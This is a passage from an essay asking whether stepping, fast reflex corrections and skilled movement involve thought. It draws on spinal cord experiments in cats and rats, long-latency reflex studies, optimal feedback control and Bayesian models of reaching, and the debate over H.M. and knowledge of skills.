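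Physiologists now call such a circuit a central pattern generator, meaning that it can produce a rhythm without receiving a rhythmic signal. Graham Brown proposed that it has two halves, one exciting the flexors and the other the extensors, and that each inhibits the other while it is active. He realised that this would not be enough to produce a rhythm, because one half might stay active. Something has to reduce the active half's activity, for instance a gradual weakening of its response, so that the other half can take over until it weakens in turn.

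Sherrington never championed the discovery, and other scientists largely ignored it for half a century. Interest revived after 1961, when Donald Wilson showed that locusts could go on beating their wings, though more slowly, without sensory signals from the wings. Later researchers recorded the alternating pattern in the nerves of cats immobilised with drugs and in spinal cords removed from newborn mice. Since no legs were moving in these experiments, sensations of movement could not have driven the rhythm.

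Graham Brown thought that the spinal rhythm might be enough for a cat walking over an even surface, but that a cat stalking prey over rough ground would need reflexes to adjust it. This is a little like Ryle's distinction between a man who takes care and one who doesn't, except that neither cat has to be thinking.

In an intact animal, signals from the brain start and stop the stepping and influence its speed. *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion* (Rybak, Shevtsova and colleagues, 2024) presents a computer model of how these signals work together with feedback from the legs. In the model of a cat with a cut spinal cord, the circuit for each leg keeps the leg straight until feedback triggers the next swing. This feedback comes from the muscles at the front of the hip, which stretch as the treadmill carries the leg backwards. A faster belt stretches these muscles sooner,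 so the leg steps sooner. The cat's steps can therefore match the belt's speed without the cord calculating that speed.

The model of the intact cat behaves like this only at speeds below about 0.4 metres a second. At higher speeds, signals from the brain excite the spinal circuit enough to sustain its own rhythm and also weaken the feedback from the legs. On this account, Sherrington was roughly right about cats with a cut cord and intact cats moving slowly, and Graham Brown was roughly right about intact cats walking at an ordinary speed. Graham Brown's cats had a cut cord and no feedback, but the fresh cut was a strong stimulus that may have replaced the missing signals from the brain.

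The model reproduces how long real cats spend on each part of a step, which is good evidence that the spinal cord could work this way. It is weaker evidence that the cord actually works this way, because a different circuit might produce the same timings and many of the model's connections are based on research on mice.

### Cats on treadmills

*Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews about fifty years of research on what the spinal cord can do by itself. In some of the best-known experiments, Serge Rossignol, Reggie Edgerton and their students cut the spinal cords of adult cats, held up the front of each cat's body and put its hind legs on a moving treadmill. At first the legs dragged. After weeks of daily training, they stepped again, and sped up or slowed down with the belt.

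Cats with cut spinal cords can recover the ability to step without treadmill training. In *The recovery of standing and locomotion after spinal cord injury*, Harnie, Doelman and colleagues (2019) divided twelve such cats into three groups of four. One group trained on a treadmill, another had rhythmic massage of the calf muscles, and the third had no treatment. Six weeks after the operation, ten of the twelve could step with their hind legs, including all eight that had not trained on the treadmill. Two of the ten stepped only when an experimenter pinched the skin under the tail, which makes the cord more excitable.

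Three of those eight had not been on the treadmill since the operation, yet they stepped on their first day of testing. Most of the cats that recovered could keep up with a belt moving at a metre a second. They could also step on a treadmill with one belt moving more than twice as fast as the other, which none of them had practised. Harnie and colleagues concluded that the circuits for stepping had survived the cut and started working once the cord became excitable enough, so the cats had not relearned how to step.

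The experiment had only four cats in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit of training. The two cats that never recovered were both in the treadmill group, which Harnie and colleagues attributed to coincidence. Even so, the experiment makes recovery on a treadmill poor evidence that the spinal cord learns, though such recovery is still good evidence that the cord can adjust the cat's steps.

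The spinal cord also adjusts its response to an obstacle according to what the leg is doing. According to Grau and colleagues, if something touches the top of the paw while the leg is swinging forward, the leg bends more, which helps to lift it over the obstacle. If the same thing touches the paw while the leg is on its way back, the leg straightens, which is useful because a cat that bent a leg it was standing on might fall. To respond differently to the same touch, the circuit must change state over the course of the step.

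If the paw meets an obstacle at the same point in several swings, the leg bends more each time, and it keeps doing so for several steps after the researchers remove the obstacle. *LEARNING WITHOUT A BRAIN* describes a related study, in which Chad Heng and Ray de Leon found that the completely severed spinal cords of young rats could adapt the animals' stepping to changed surroundings.

The extra bending is better evidence of learning than recovery on a treadmill, because the leg is doing something new as a result of what has happened to it. The bending would occur if each touch left the flexor circuit a little more excitable and the effect took several steps to wear off. It would also occur if the cord expected the obstacle to be there. We can't tell from the bending alone which description is better, but the first doesn't require the cord to expect anything.

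### Learning in an isolated spinal cord

Grau's laboratory has looked for learning more directly. The researchers cut the spinal cords of rats and gave each rat a shock to a leg muscle whenever the leg straightened. The shock made the leg bend. Over about half an hour, the leg stayed bent for longer and longer, so the rat received fewer shocks. Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever position its own leg was in. The partners' legs jerked but did not stay bent for longer.

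The trained rats responded to the relation between leg position and shock. If shocks alone made legs bend for longer, the partners would have changed too. Psychologists call this instrumental learning, or learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour. When the researchers later gave both groups shocks that depended on leg position, the trained rats learned faster than rats that had never been shocked, while the partners failed to learn at all. RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes a similar experiment in which the spinal cords of mice learned to reposition a leg in ten minutes and retained this the next day.

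The laboratory also found that the timing of shocks affects whether the cord can learn. After 180 shocks that had nothing to do with leg position, the cord could no longer learn, whether the shocks had come at regular or irregular intervals. After 900 irregular shocks it could not learn either, but after 900 regular ones it could learn normally, so it must be sensitive to whether the shocks are regular. The regular shocks had this effect even when the researchers left out half of them at random, as long as the rest kept to the original schedule.

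Grau and colleagues suspected that the circuit for stepping was keeping time. To test this, they cut the cord again, between that circuit and the lower part where the leg learning takes place. Regular shocks then did as much harm as irregular ones. Grau and colleagues describe the cord's sensitivity to regularity as a "cognitive-like ability to abstract relations".

The phrase is reasonable if it means that the cord does something psychologists once thought only a brain could do. Keeping time through a missing shock is also more than a response to the present moment. But the explanation that Grau and colleagues favour is fairly simple. A child's swing keeps its rhythm through a missed push without working out when the next one is due. The cord's sensitivity to regularity also has narrow effects, as far as anyone has found. It changes how easily a leg can learn, whereas a person who notices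 that a noise is regular can use that to look for a dripping tap.

Critics object that the spinal cord only strengthens a response it already had, whereas real learning forms a new association. Grau and colleagues reply that this would rule out some standard examples of learning in the brain. For example, an animal will learn to blink at a tone if a puff of air always follows the tone, and neuroscientists think this learning builds on a connection already present in the cerebellum. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the cord cannot learn, but it gives us no reason to think that either kind of learning involves thought.

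Grau and colleagues also report that the rat needs its spinal cord to learn to keep its leg bent, but not to keep it bent afterwards. When they cut the nerve to the leg after half an hour of training, or removed the part of the cord that the learning depends on, the leg stayed bent. Part of what the rat had learned was stored where the nerve meets the muscle, and few people would say that thinking happens there.

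Second, the learning seems to depend on the injury. A chemical called GABA normally damps activity in an adult's spinal cord, but after a complete cut it can have the opposite effect. Rats given a drug that restored the damping failed to learn. Grau and colleagues accept that a healthy adult cord may therefore be fairly fixed, though they add that the brain may also need less damping to learn. So we can't assume that a healthy person's spinal cord is learning in this way when they walk.

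The brain can, however, change a healthy spinal cord. Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for making a simple spinal reflex stronger or weaker. After long training, the researchers cut the cord above the part that produces the reflex, and the change remained. Some of what a cord can do without a brain may therefore be what the brain trained it to do, much as Lotze suspected of the frog.

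### What happens in people

Researchers cannot cut a healthy person's spinal cord to see whether the legs still step, so the evidence about humans is indirect and comes mainly from people with injuries. Studies of other primates don't help much. An attempt to produce the stepping pattern in macaques with cut cords failed, and in marmosets researchers found parts of the pattern but never all of it at once.

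*Rare phenomena of central rhythm and pattern generation* (Minassian, Bayart and colleagues, 2023) describes a 23-year-old man who had lost all movement and feeling in his legs after a traffic accident. Doctors had placed electrodes over the lower part of his spinal cord to try to relieve his severe muscle spasms. As he lay on his back, steady stimulation sometimes produced rhythmic activity in his leg muscles. In some recordings, muscles that bend the ankle in opposite directions alternated, and some muscles in the left leg alternated with the same muscles in the right.

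On twelve occasions, the muscle at the front of the shin skipped one or more beats of the rhythm while other muscles in the same leg stayed active. In four of these cases it resumed exactly on the beat, so something must have been keeping time while it was silent. Minassian and colleagues take this as evidence that the human spinal cord has one set of circuits that produces the rhythm and another that distributes it to the muscles, as researchers have proposed for cats and mice.

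The same man shows why a rhythm alone is not enough to identify a stepping circuit. His legs also contracted slowly and repeatedly without stimulation. Earlier researchers had seen similar contractions in other patients as signs of such a circuit, but his involved the same muscles in the same proportions as his spasms did. Minassian and colleagues think they were probably just spasms that kept recurring, perhaps because of his injured hip.

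This evidence comes from one man, who was lying down. His muscles never produced the full pattern of walking, and they alternated only while the electrodes were stimulating his spinal cord. The experiment makes it more likely that people have a central pattern generator for walking, but it does not show that a human spinal cord could produce walking by itself, as a cat's nearly can in the hind legs.

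Balance is probably one reason for the difference, since researchers supported the front of the body for the cats on treadmills. *Spinal sensorimotor circuits play a prominent role in hindlimb locomotor recovery* describes three cats whose hind legs had begun to step again after two partial cuts to the cord, one on each side. When the researchers then cut the cord completely, the hind legs stepped on a treadmill the next day, although this usually takes at least three weeks. But the spinal circuits could not restore the cats' posture or the coordination between their front and hind legs.

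A walking person must keep a tall body upright on two feet, and for much of each step on only one. Balance depends partly on signals from the eyes and inner ear, which go to the brain and can't reach a spinal cord that an injury has cut off from it. The brain also needs information about what the legs are doing, as Ian Waterman's case shows. Harnie and colleagues suggest that some people with severe spinal injuries may learn to walk again the way Waterman did, by consciously planning every step, which would explain why walking no longer feels automatic to them.

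### Is anything the spinal cord does thought?

These experiments suggest a quick argument that stepping is not thought. The spinal cord can produce stepping, and nothing a spinal cord can do is thought.

The second premise is hard to defend. We have seen how difficult it is to establish that the cord is not conscious, and a lack of consciousness would matter only to people who think that all thought is conscious. All the thinking we know about happens in the brain, but that is not a good reason to exclude the cord in advance. If a spinal cord could do long division, we would hardly conclude that long division takes no thought.

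The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have no objection to cognition in the spinal cord, according to the blog post *Refining "We need a MotC" 2* (2010). The post also reports that Allen, Grau and Meagher argued in 2009 that the cord is capable of classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because another regularly follows it. If such conditioning is cognitive, then the cord has a kind of cognition. But one could instead conclude that simple conditioning was never cognitive, a response James would have predicted. Philosophers also often use "cognition" for much more than thought.

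When a cat's spinal cord is cut off from its brain, the part of the cord that moves the hind legs receives nothing from the eyes and has no access to what the cat wants or remembers. The legs can still step, match the speed of a treadmill, and lift a paw over something it has touched. So none of these movements requires sight, a plan or a belief about the ground. Anyone who counts stepping as thought because it is rhythmic and adjusts quickly must be using "thought" in the broadest of the four senses.

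Even if stepping doesn't require the brain, intact animals may still use their brains to step. In the model by Rybak and colleagues, signals from the brain make an intact cat at an ordinary walking speed produce its rhythm differently from a cat with a cut spinal cord.

Brain scans also provide direct evidence that healthy animals use their brains to walk. In *Cerebellar Metabolic Connectivity during Treadmill Walking before and after Unilateral Dopamine Depletion*, Endepols, Apetz and colleagues (2024) injected rats with a tracer that collects in active tissue, let them walk on a flat treadmill for fifty minutes and then scanned their brains. The middle of the cerebellum, which helps to time and coordinate movement, was much more active than when the belt was off and the rats could do as they liked. Most of the cerebral cortex was less active. These rats had trained on the treadmill for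 three weeks. Endepols and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which rats with only four days' practice had more activity in the motor cortex, and suggest that those rats were still learning and not yet walking automatically.

In an intact walker, the brain also does much more than keep the legs moving. A cat with a cut spinal cord lifts its hind paw after hitting an obstacle, but a man on a pavement sees a kerb several steps ahead and shortens his stride to meet it. We can't learn from experiments on isolated cords whether that adjustment involves thought, because the cord can't make it alone. The brain's involvement doesn't settle the question either, since the brain also keeps us breathing and hardly anyone would call that thinking.

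## Are fast automatic corrections a kind of reasoning?

A woman is carrying a cup of tea when someone bumps her other arm, and her hand steadies the cup before she has had time to decide anything. This is a stronger candidate for thought than the stepping of a cat with a cut spinal cord, because the correction suits what she is doing. If she had been leaning on a table, her arm would have needed to do the opposite. Scientists often explain that the nervous system makes such corrections by inferring where the body is from unreliable signals and then working out the best command. If that is literally true, something very like reasoning may happen in a tenth of a second without the person being aware of it.

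### The first tenth of a second

To study these corrections, researchers jolt a person's arm and record the activity of the muscles. *The intelligent reflex* (Krakauer, 2019) describes three successive responses. The short-latency reflex, which doctors test with a hammer, comes 20 to 50 milliseconds after the jolt. Receptors in the stretched muscle excite cells in the spinal cord, which make the same muscle contract and resist the stretch. The long-latency reflex follows at 50 to 100 milliseconds, and voluntary responses come after more than 100 milliseconds. The physiologist Peter Hammond first described the long-latency reflex in 1955. Scientists have argued about it ever since, because it comes too early to be an ordinary voluntary reaction and yet can change with what the person intends to do.

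Marsden, Merton and Morton published a famous example in 1981. People crouched and used their left hand to hold a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance. Their right hand held either a table or a cup of tea, which the researchers later replaced with purpose-built apparatus. When the handle pulled, the muscle that straightens the right elbow produced a long-latency response. The muscle contracted if the hand was holding the table, which helped to steady the body, but the response reversed if the hand was holding the cup, which kept the tea from spilling. Krakauer reports that Marsden and his colleagues concluded that the choice between these responses is "made at a subconscious level" and may not match what the person consciously thinks appropriate.

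Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012), in *Influence of the behavioral goal and environmental obstacles on rapid feedback responses*, varied the shape of the target. People reached for either a small circle or a long rectangle, and an unexpected push knocked the hand off course. When the target was the circle, a reflex correction brought the hand back towards it. When it was the rectangle, they went along with the push, since another part of the rectangle would do just as well. As Krakauer points out, participants knew the shape of the target but did not know they would respond this way.

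The correction can also depend on what the person will do next. *Task-dependent coarticulation of movement sequences* reports that when people reached for two targets in a row, their long-latency response to a push varied with the position of the second target.

Krakauer calls such reflexes intelligent, meaning that they are flexible and directed at a goal. They are clearly both, but it is less clear how much of the processing happens after the jolt. In an experiment by Edward Evarts and Jun Tanji, monkeys were instructed before each jolt whether to respond by pushing or pulling a handle. Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, reports that cells in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, began to respond about 20 milliseconds after the jolt, in much the same way whatever the instruction. At about 40 milliseconds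 their activity began to reflect the instruction, early enough to explain a change in muscle activity at about 70 milliseconds.

The monkeys therefore didn't have to choose between pushing and pulling in those 40 milliseconds. A driver who holds her foot over the brake as she passes a school has already partly prepared to stop for a child. The person holding the tea may similarly have prepared a response that suits a cup, and the pull only triggers it.

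Preparation can't be the whole explanation, because the response also has to fit an unpredictable jolt. Pruszynski and colleagues applied forces to either the shoulder or the elbow of monkeys, choosing the forces so that the shoulder moved by the same amount in both cases. A force on the elbow also moves the shoulder, so the nervous system has to combine signals from both joints to determine where the force was applied. Cells in the motor cortex at first responded identically to both forces, but began to respond differently 40 to 50 milliseconds after the jolt. About 20 milliseconds later, the muscles responded appropriately. If any part of a reflex deserves to be called an inference, it is probably this one, because the nervous system combines two signals to determine something it couldn't determine from either alone.

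The long-latency reflex passes at least partly through the cortex. Some people with Klippel-Feil syndrome have a pathway from the motor cortex that branches to both sides of the spinal cord, so they make unwanted movements with one hand when they move the other. If a researcher stretches the finger muscles of one hand, the short-latency reflex occurs only in that hand, but the long-latency reflex occurs in both. The signal must therefore have reached the motor cortex, or an area that sends signals to it, before returning to the muscles. But some long-latency activity still occurs without the motor cortex, and Pruszynski thinks many other parts of the nervous system contribute.

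The spinal cord's own contribution is also less crude than the knee-jerk reflex suggests. *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex* reports that the task had some influence on the short-latency reflex, mainly in muscles around the shoulder, and a stronger influence on the later part of the long-latency reflex. When researchers jolt the elbow and wrist together, the fastest reflex in the elbow muscles can depend on how far the hand has moved from its target rather than on how far those muscles have stretched. Telling people not to resist changes the slower reflex but not this fast one. We therefore can't draw a simple line between a mechanical spinal cord and an intelligent brain, and it is better to ask what the corrections involve.

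### Correcting only the errors that matter

People achieve the same goal repeatedly but hardly ever make exactly the same movement twice, and their movements vary most in details that don't affect the result. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan started from this fact in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), which proposed an alternative to many earlier theories. According to those theories, the nervous system calculates an ideal path for a movement and then cancels every departure from it, as an engineer could do to steady a robot's hand. If that were so, there would be no reason for harmless departures to grow larger than others.

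In their theory, optimal feedback control, the nervous system has no ideal path to follow. Instead, it does the following continually as the movement unfolds:

1. It estimates the current state of the body, such as where the hand is and how fast it is moving. To do this, it predicts the state from the last estimate and command, then adjusts the prediction towards what the senses report.
2. It weighs the errors that matter to the task against the effort of correcting them. Engineers call the rule for adding these up a cost function.
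3. It sends the muscles the command that keeps the expected cost of the rest of the movement as low as possible.

A simplified version needs only three equations:

*estimate* = *prediction* + *K* × (*sensed state* − *prediction*)

*cost* = *q* × *error*² + *r* × *command*²

*command* = −*L* × *estimate*

*K* sets how much the senses can change the prediction, *q* is how much an error matters, and *r* is how much effort matters. The last equation is the control policy, a rule that maps the state of the body and the task to motor commands. Its estimate is how far the hand is from its goal, and the minus sign means that the command pushes against that error. The value of *L* depends on the costs and on how the body moves. In the full version, Todorov and Jordan replace the single letters with grids of numbers, so the same equations can handle position, speed and force together, and they add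 noise to the movements and the senses.

Suppose a hand is 2 centimetres off course, so a correction of *u* centimetres would leave an error of 2 − *u*. If the weight on error, *q*, is 3 and the weight on effort, *r*, is 1, the total penalty is 3(2 − *u*)² + *u*². The best correction is 1.5 centimetres, which gives a penalty of 3. Correcting the whole error would give a penalty of 4, and ignoring it would give 12. If the error makes no difference to the task, *q* is 0 and the best correction is zero, because only effort adds to the penalty.

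In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan give another reason to leave harmless errors alone. Muscles are noisy, and the noise grows with the size of the command, so an unnecessary correction could introduce an error that matters. They show mathematically that minimal intervention is best for a wide range of tasks.

They also simulated two points that started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. The points always finished close together, but the place varied a good deal between attempts. When the task was instead to keep the midpoint between them at zero, each point could stop in a different place as long as the other compensated.

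The same reasoning explains the results with the circle and the rectangle. A push along the length of the rectangle causes an error that doesn't matter, so the theory predicts that people won't correct it. With the cup and the table, the pull is the same but a different error matters in each case.

A theorist who could choose the costs after seeing a movement could make almost any movement look like the best one. The theory is more convincing when it predicts how a movement will change. In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, a point had to pass through two small targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and when one target was made smaller, the path varied even less there. They report that people behaved in much the same way. This is good evidence that the theory describes how people control movement, but it is not yet evidence that the nervous system calculates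 costs.

### How far to trust the senses

The number *K* matters most to the question of reasoning, because choosing it well means weighing evidence. Both the senses and predictions are unreliable. Bayesian estimation uses probability theory to combine what one already expects with new evidence, according to how reliable each is.

In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people do this when they reach. People reached for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor that a computer had shifted to one side. The shift varied from one reach to the next, with an average of 1 centimetre and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.5 centimetres. Practice gave them a chance to learn how the shift varied. Halfway through each reach, they either glimpsed the cursor, sharp or blurred, or didn't see it at all.

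Suppose that on one reach the glimpse suggests a shift of 2 centimetres. That is possible but larger than usual, so some of it is probably a mistake about where the cursor was. If both the shifts and the mistakes follow a normal curve, and *s* is the standard deviation of the mistakes, the best value of *K* is:

*K* = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + *s*²)

After a fairly sharp glimpse, with *s* equal to 0.5, *K* is 0.5. The best estimate is 1 + 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 1.5 centimetres, halfway between the expected shift and the sensed one. After a blurrier glimpse, with *s* equal to 1, *K* falls to 0.2 and the best estimate is 1.2 centimetres. For someone who saw nothing, the best estimate is the average shift of 1 centimetre.

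Körding and Wolpert's participants followed this pattern. The more blurred the glimpse, the less they relied on it and the more they corrected for the average shift. Nobody had told them the average shift or how much the shifts varied, and few people could do the calculation on paper in the time it takes to move a hand.

Corrections that rely on sight are slower than long-latency reflexes, so this experiment doesn't show that reflexes weigh evidence in the same way. But Pruszynski cites evidence that long-latency reflexes include a prediction of where the limb is heading, and that this prediction depends on the forces the person has learned to expect. In other experiments, these reflexes changed as people learned to move against an unfamiliar force, and changed more in those who learned more.

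### From "as if" to inference

A careful statistician would also have arrived at the estimates of 1.5 and 1.2 centimetres, but this doesn't show that the nervous system inferred them, because a pair of springs could produce the same values. Suppose a ring slides along a ruler, with one spring pulling it towards the 1-centimetre mark and another pulling it towards the 2-centimetre mark. Each spring pulls harder the further the ring is from its mark. If the springs are equally stiff, the ring settles at 1.5 centimetres. If the first is four times as stiff as the second, it settles at 1.2. The ring's resting position fits the Bayesian equation exactly, although nobody would say that the springs infer anything.

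This is a more serious objection than Searle's falling stone. The stone has no parts that correspond to two sources of evidence or their reliability, but every term in the equation corresponds to something in the ring and springs. So we can't show that a nervous system infers by showing that its output matches that of an inference.

The usual reply is that springs are not flexible. Someone would have to replace them whenever the evidence became less reliable, whereas people changed how much they relied on the cursor from one reach to the next. They probably hadn't just learned by trial and error what to do after each kind of glimpse. Körding and Wolpert showed them where the cursor had ended up only on reaches with a sharp glimpse, so they couldn't learn from the results how much to correct after a blurred one. People still relied less on the blurred glimpses. The simplest explanation is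 that their nervous systems had separate information about the usual shift and the reliability of the glimpse, and combined the two when needed.

We could improve the springs to match. A camera could measure the blur and a motor could loosen the second spring, while another device recorded past shifts and moved the first spring to their average. Engineers already do this much more neatly with the Kalman filter, which helps navigation systems track a vehicle's position. Todorov and Jordan use a version of it for the first of their three equations. It is no longer obvious that such a device infers nothing.

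Whether a fast automatic correction counts as reasoning depends on what inference requires. On a strict view, a person infers a conclusion only if she accepts some premises and draws the conclusion because she sees that it follows from them. Searle's inference about the 1996 election fits this view, but no reflex could, because the person never considers the premises. On a looser view, a system infers if states that carry evidence lead it, because of what they represent, to a state that represents what the evidence supports. Stich was willing to allow inference from states that are not beliefs, so he could accept the looser view.

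Even the looser view requires representations, and philosophers disagree about whether the motor system has any. In *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, Burnston describes a dispute over whether Bayesian theories require representations. Those who think they do argue that the models in these theories resemble the structure of the world and can misrepresent it. Their opponents reply that a model can fail to match the world without misrepresenting it. Burnston tries to stay neutral but prefers a fairly undemanding notion of representation.

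If Körding and Wolpert had secretly removed the shift, people would presumably have kept correcting for it for a while, then gradually stopped. We would naturally say that something in them still stood for a shift that no longer existed. Learning sets this state to the average shift and resets it when the average changes, so it can be right or wrong in a more interesting sense than an ordinary spring can. We wouldn't say the spring was mistaken about the shift, because it can't learn to match the shifts that occur. On the looser view, this seems enough to say that the motor system infers, though a navigation system also infers on that view.

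### Can there be costs that nobody represents?

Optimal feedback control also defines the best command as the one with the lowest cost, and some philosophers and scientists doubt that anything in the brain represents costs. In *Embodied skillful performance*, Hipólito, Baltieri and colleagues (2021) object to what they call instructionism, the view that skilled movement consists in carrying out instructions contained in a representation. They think optimal control theories assume this, because in those theories one part of the system works out a motor command from the costs and another carries it out. They argue that the brain doesn't literally contain a detailed list of instructions for moving the body.

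Hipólito and colleagues object that a cost function reduces everything about a movement to a single number, which they think is too little to describe the variety of skilled action. They also object that the standard version of the theory has no place for actions people perform to find something out. A mountaineer who leans on a hold to test it spends effort and risks a slip to become less uncertain, but in the standard equations a command can't reduce uncertainty. They accept that Todorov and Jordan's extended version may be an exception. This second objection is strongest for deliberate, exploratory movements and matters less for a reflex that lasts a twentieth of a second.

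They prefer the theory of active inference, which replaces costs with expectations about sensory signals. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, by Parr, Ramstead and Friston, explains how this could produce movement. To lift a foot, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals the leg muscles would produce during the lift. The actual signals don't match at first, because the foot is still on the ground. The spinal cord responds to the difference by making the muscles contract, and the difference no longer drives the muscles once the signals match the prediction. The brain also sends a measure of confidence, which makes the reflex stronger or weaker.

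In this theory, a simple reflex reduces the difference, much as a thermostat does, so nothing has to work out which muscle commands would lift the foot. Parr and colleagues consider their approach largely compatible with optimal control and other theories, which they think often express similar ideas in different terms. If they are right, we can't tell from a well-chosen correction whether anything in the nervous system represented its cost.

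Even without cost functions, supporters of active inference still describe the brain as making inferences, because they treat its expectations as Bayesian beliefs that it updates as the evidence changes. Hipólito and colleagues deny that organisms use the theory's models, and so avoid the conclusion that the brain reasons. On their view, only scientists use the models, to describe how a body and its surroundings interact, just as meteorologists use models to describe storms.

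That position is coherent, but evidence about the nervous system could count against it. In *A Revised Computational Neuroanatomy for Motor Control*, Haar and Donchin describe an influential proposal by Shadmehr and Krakauer that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, evaluate costs, while the cerebellum predicts the state of the body and the motor areas of the cortex generate commands. If researchers found that activity in the basal ganglia tracked the cost of a movement when everything else stayed the same, and that altering this activity changed the movement, it would be hard to insist that only the scientists were using costs. The evidence is still mixed. Haar and Donchin argue that each motor area of the cortex has its own loops through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, and they mention recent findings of reward signals in the cerebellum that complicate the proposed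 division of functions.

Philosophers also disagree about where the goals come from. A cost function needs a goal, and in most experiments the researcher provides one, for example by telling people to reach for the rectangle. According to Burnston, the philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks that the person's intention often sets the goal. If so, a correction could be sensible because it serves something the person has sensibly decided to do, even if the correction itself involves no further reasoning. For example, the woman's reflex is useful because she wants to keep her tea in the cup.

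Burnston argues instead that the motor system can select goals and start suitable behaviour without first receiving those goals from a higher level of thought. The cup experiment fits both this view and Rescorla's. The reflex may seem to support Burnston, since Marsden and his colleagues thought it might not agree with what the person considered appropriate. It also fits Rescorla's view because people presumably knew they were holding a cup and did not want to spill it.

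### Is an inference always a thought?

Even if the motor system does infer in the looser sense, it doesn't follow that anything in a reflex is thought, because so little is needed to count as inference in that sense. A navigation system infers a car's position from a satellite signal and a wheel sensor, but most people would say that the driver does the thinking. Those who use "thought" for any information processing that guides flexible behaviour can say that the driver and the navigation system both think, and can count the long-latency reflex as thought too. They may find the reflex a better example than stepping, because it varies with the purpose of the action as well as with the ground.

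If reasoning requires concepts, a correction counts as reasoning only if the states involved in it can recombine as concepts do, as Evans's generality constraint demands. Hipólito and colleagues report that the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie sees some resemblance, since she holds that motor representations have identifiable parts and a kind of "grammar" for assembling them into a coherent pattern. For example, a reach can be combined with a grasp, but not with an incompatible movement of the same arm. The experiments on reflexes suggest similar flexibility, since the nervous system can combine a particular push with different targets and different subsequent movements.

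But all these combinations are of bodies, forces and targets. The state that steadies the cup, like the states that control her steps, plays no part in the woman's other inferences. Her intentions affect her reflex response to a jolt, but this doesn't make the states within the reflex available to the rest of her reasoning.

The parts may also combine differently. Burnston distinguishes representations that refer to things by arbitrary symbols from sensorimotor ones, which represent things by position on a continuous scale. An estimate of how far the cursor has shifted goes up or down with the shift it represents, whereas the word "bridge" doesn't get longer for a longer bridge. Two such estimates can blend, so that 1 centimetre and 2 centimetres become 1.2. If the woman hears from one neighbour that the bridge is open and from another that it is closed, she can't blend the two reports into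 a belief that it is slightly open.

But she can be more or less confident that it is closed, and she may adjust her confidence roughly in line with Bayesian estimation. So motor control and ordinary reasoning may well both involve weighing evidence. They differ more in what they can do with the result. Once she has decided that the bridge is probably closed, she can wonder why, ask someone else, or consider what she would do if she were wrong. A nervous system that has estimated a shift of 1.2 centimetres can move the hand by a suitable amount and improve its next estimate, but no experiment on fast corrections has found that it can do anything like wonder whether the estimate is true.

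## Does knowledge reach into skilled movement?

In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported on a man known as H.M., who had forgotten events soon after they happened ever since surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried the task and it did not even feel familiar.

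Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain has separate kinds of memory for facts and skills. They call memory for facts and events declarative, roughly because people can put it into words, and memory for skills procedural. H.M. apparently gained a skill while forgetting every fact he learned about it, so it seemed that a person could be skilled without knowing any facts about what she is doing. If so, skilled movement would have little to do with thought in the sense of reasoning with concepts, which depends on what a person knows.

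### What H.M. had to hear every day

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer reject this conclusion. They point out that someone explained the task to H.M. every time he did it, and that he used the instructions even though he later forgot them. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could use without an explanation. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when the researchers explained the tools again each day. We wouldn't call someone a skilled tennis player if she had to be told before every match what a racket is for.

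On their account, skill combines knowledge of facts, which allows a person to select the right action, with practice, which makes that action more precise. They call the gain in precision "motor acuity", which means that movements become smoother and vary less. They compare it to getting better with practice at judging the tilt of a line, which does not involve learning facts about lines. In their view, H.M. gained acuity but not a skill.

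They argue that a skilled person must at least know what she could do to begin. An archer knows that she could start by fitting an arrow to her bow. This knowledge helps her control her shooting, so she can also miss on purpose, which Aristotle considered a mark of skill. She need not be able to explain her technique. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who fights left-handers well but can't describe how. He can still swing his fists and say "this is how you do it". If that counts as putting his knowledge into words, much supposedly inexpressible knowledge is expressible. If it doesn't, people also know many ordinary facts that they can't put into words.

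Intellectualism is the view that skilled action depends on knowledge of facts. Some intellectualists go further than Stanley and Krakauer and hold that a skill consists entirely of such knowledge. For them, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride.

Stanley and Krakauer have a good reply to the claim that H.M. had a complete skill without factual knowledge, but it is less clear that his case shows such knowledge guiding movement. He was told to trace a star, but not how far to turn the pencil at each corner. Even if he needed to know what the task was, that knowledge may not have guided his fingers.

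Their argument also has little bearing on ordinary walking. They hold that the knowledge involved in skills ultimately rests on basic actions, such as grasping an object or lifting an arm. We control these voluntarily, but they aren't skills, because adults don't acquire or improve them by training. Taking a step on a pavement seems to be a basic action. A woman knows that she could get to the park by walking, but it doesn't follow that she knows any facts about how to lift her foot.

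### Is fine control itself intelligent?

The philosopher Ellen Fridland thinks that Stanley and Krakauer attribute the intelligence of skill entirely to knowledge of facts, and none of it to motor control. *Skill and motor control* (Fridland, 2016) makes the same criticism of David Papineau, who compares expert batting in cricket to a reflex. In Papineau's account, a batsman consciously decides to bat aggressively, and this decision readies a set of aggressive strokes. When the ball arrives, one of them follows automatically.

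Fridland argues that such accounts wrongly assign five features to motor control:

1. It is ballistic, which means that a movement runs to its end once it has begun. But Gordon Logan found in 1982 that expert typists could stop in the middle of a word when they heard a signal.
2. It is invariant, so that a practised movement is nearly the same each time. But even athletes' movements vary, mostly in details that don't affect the result.
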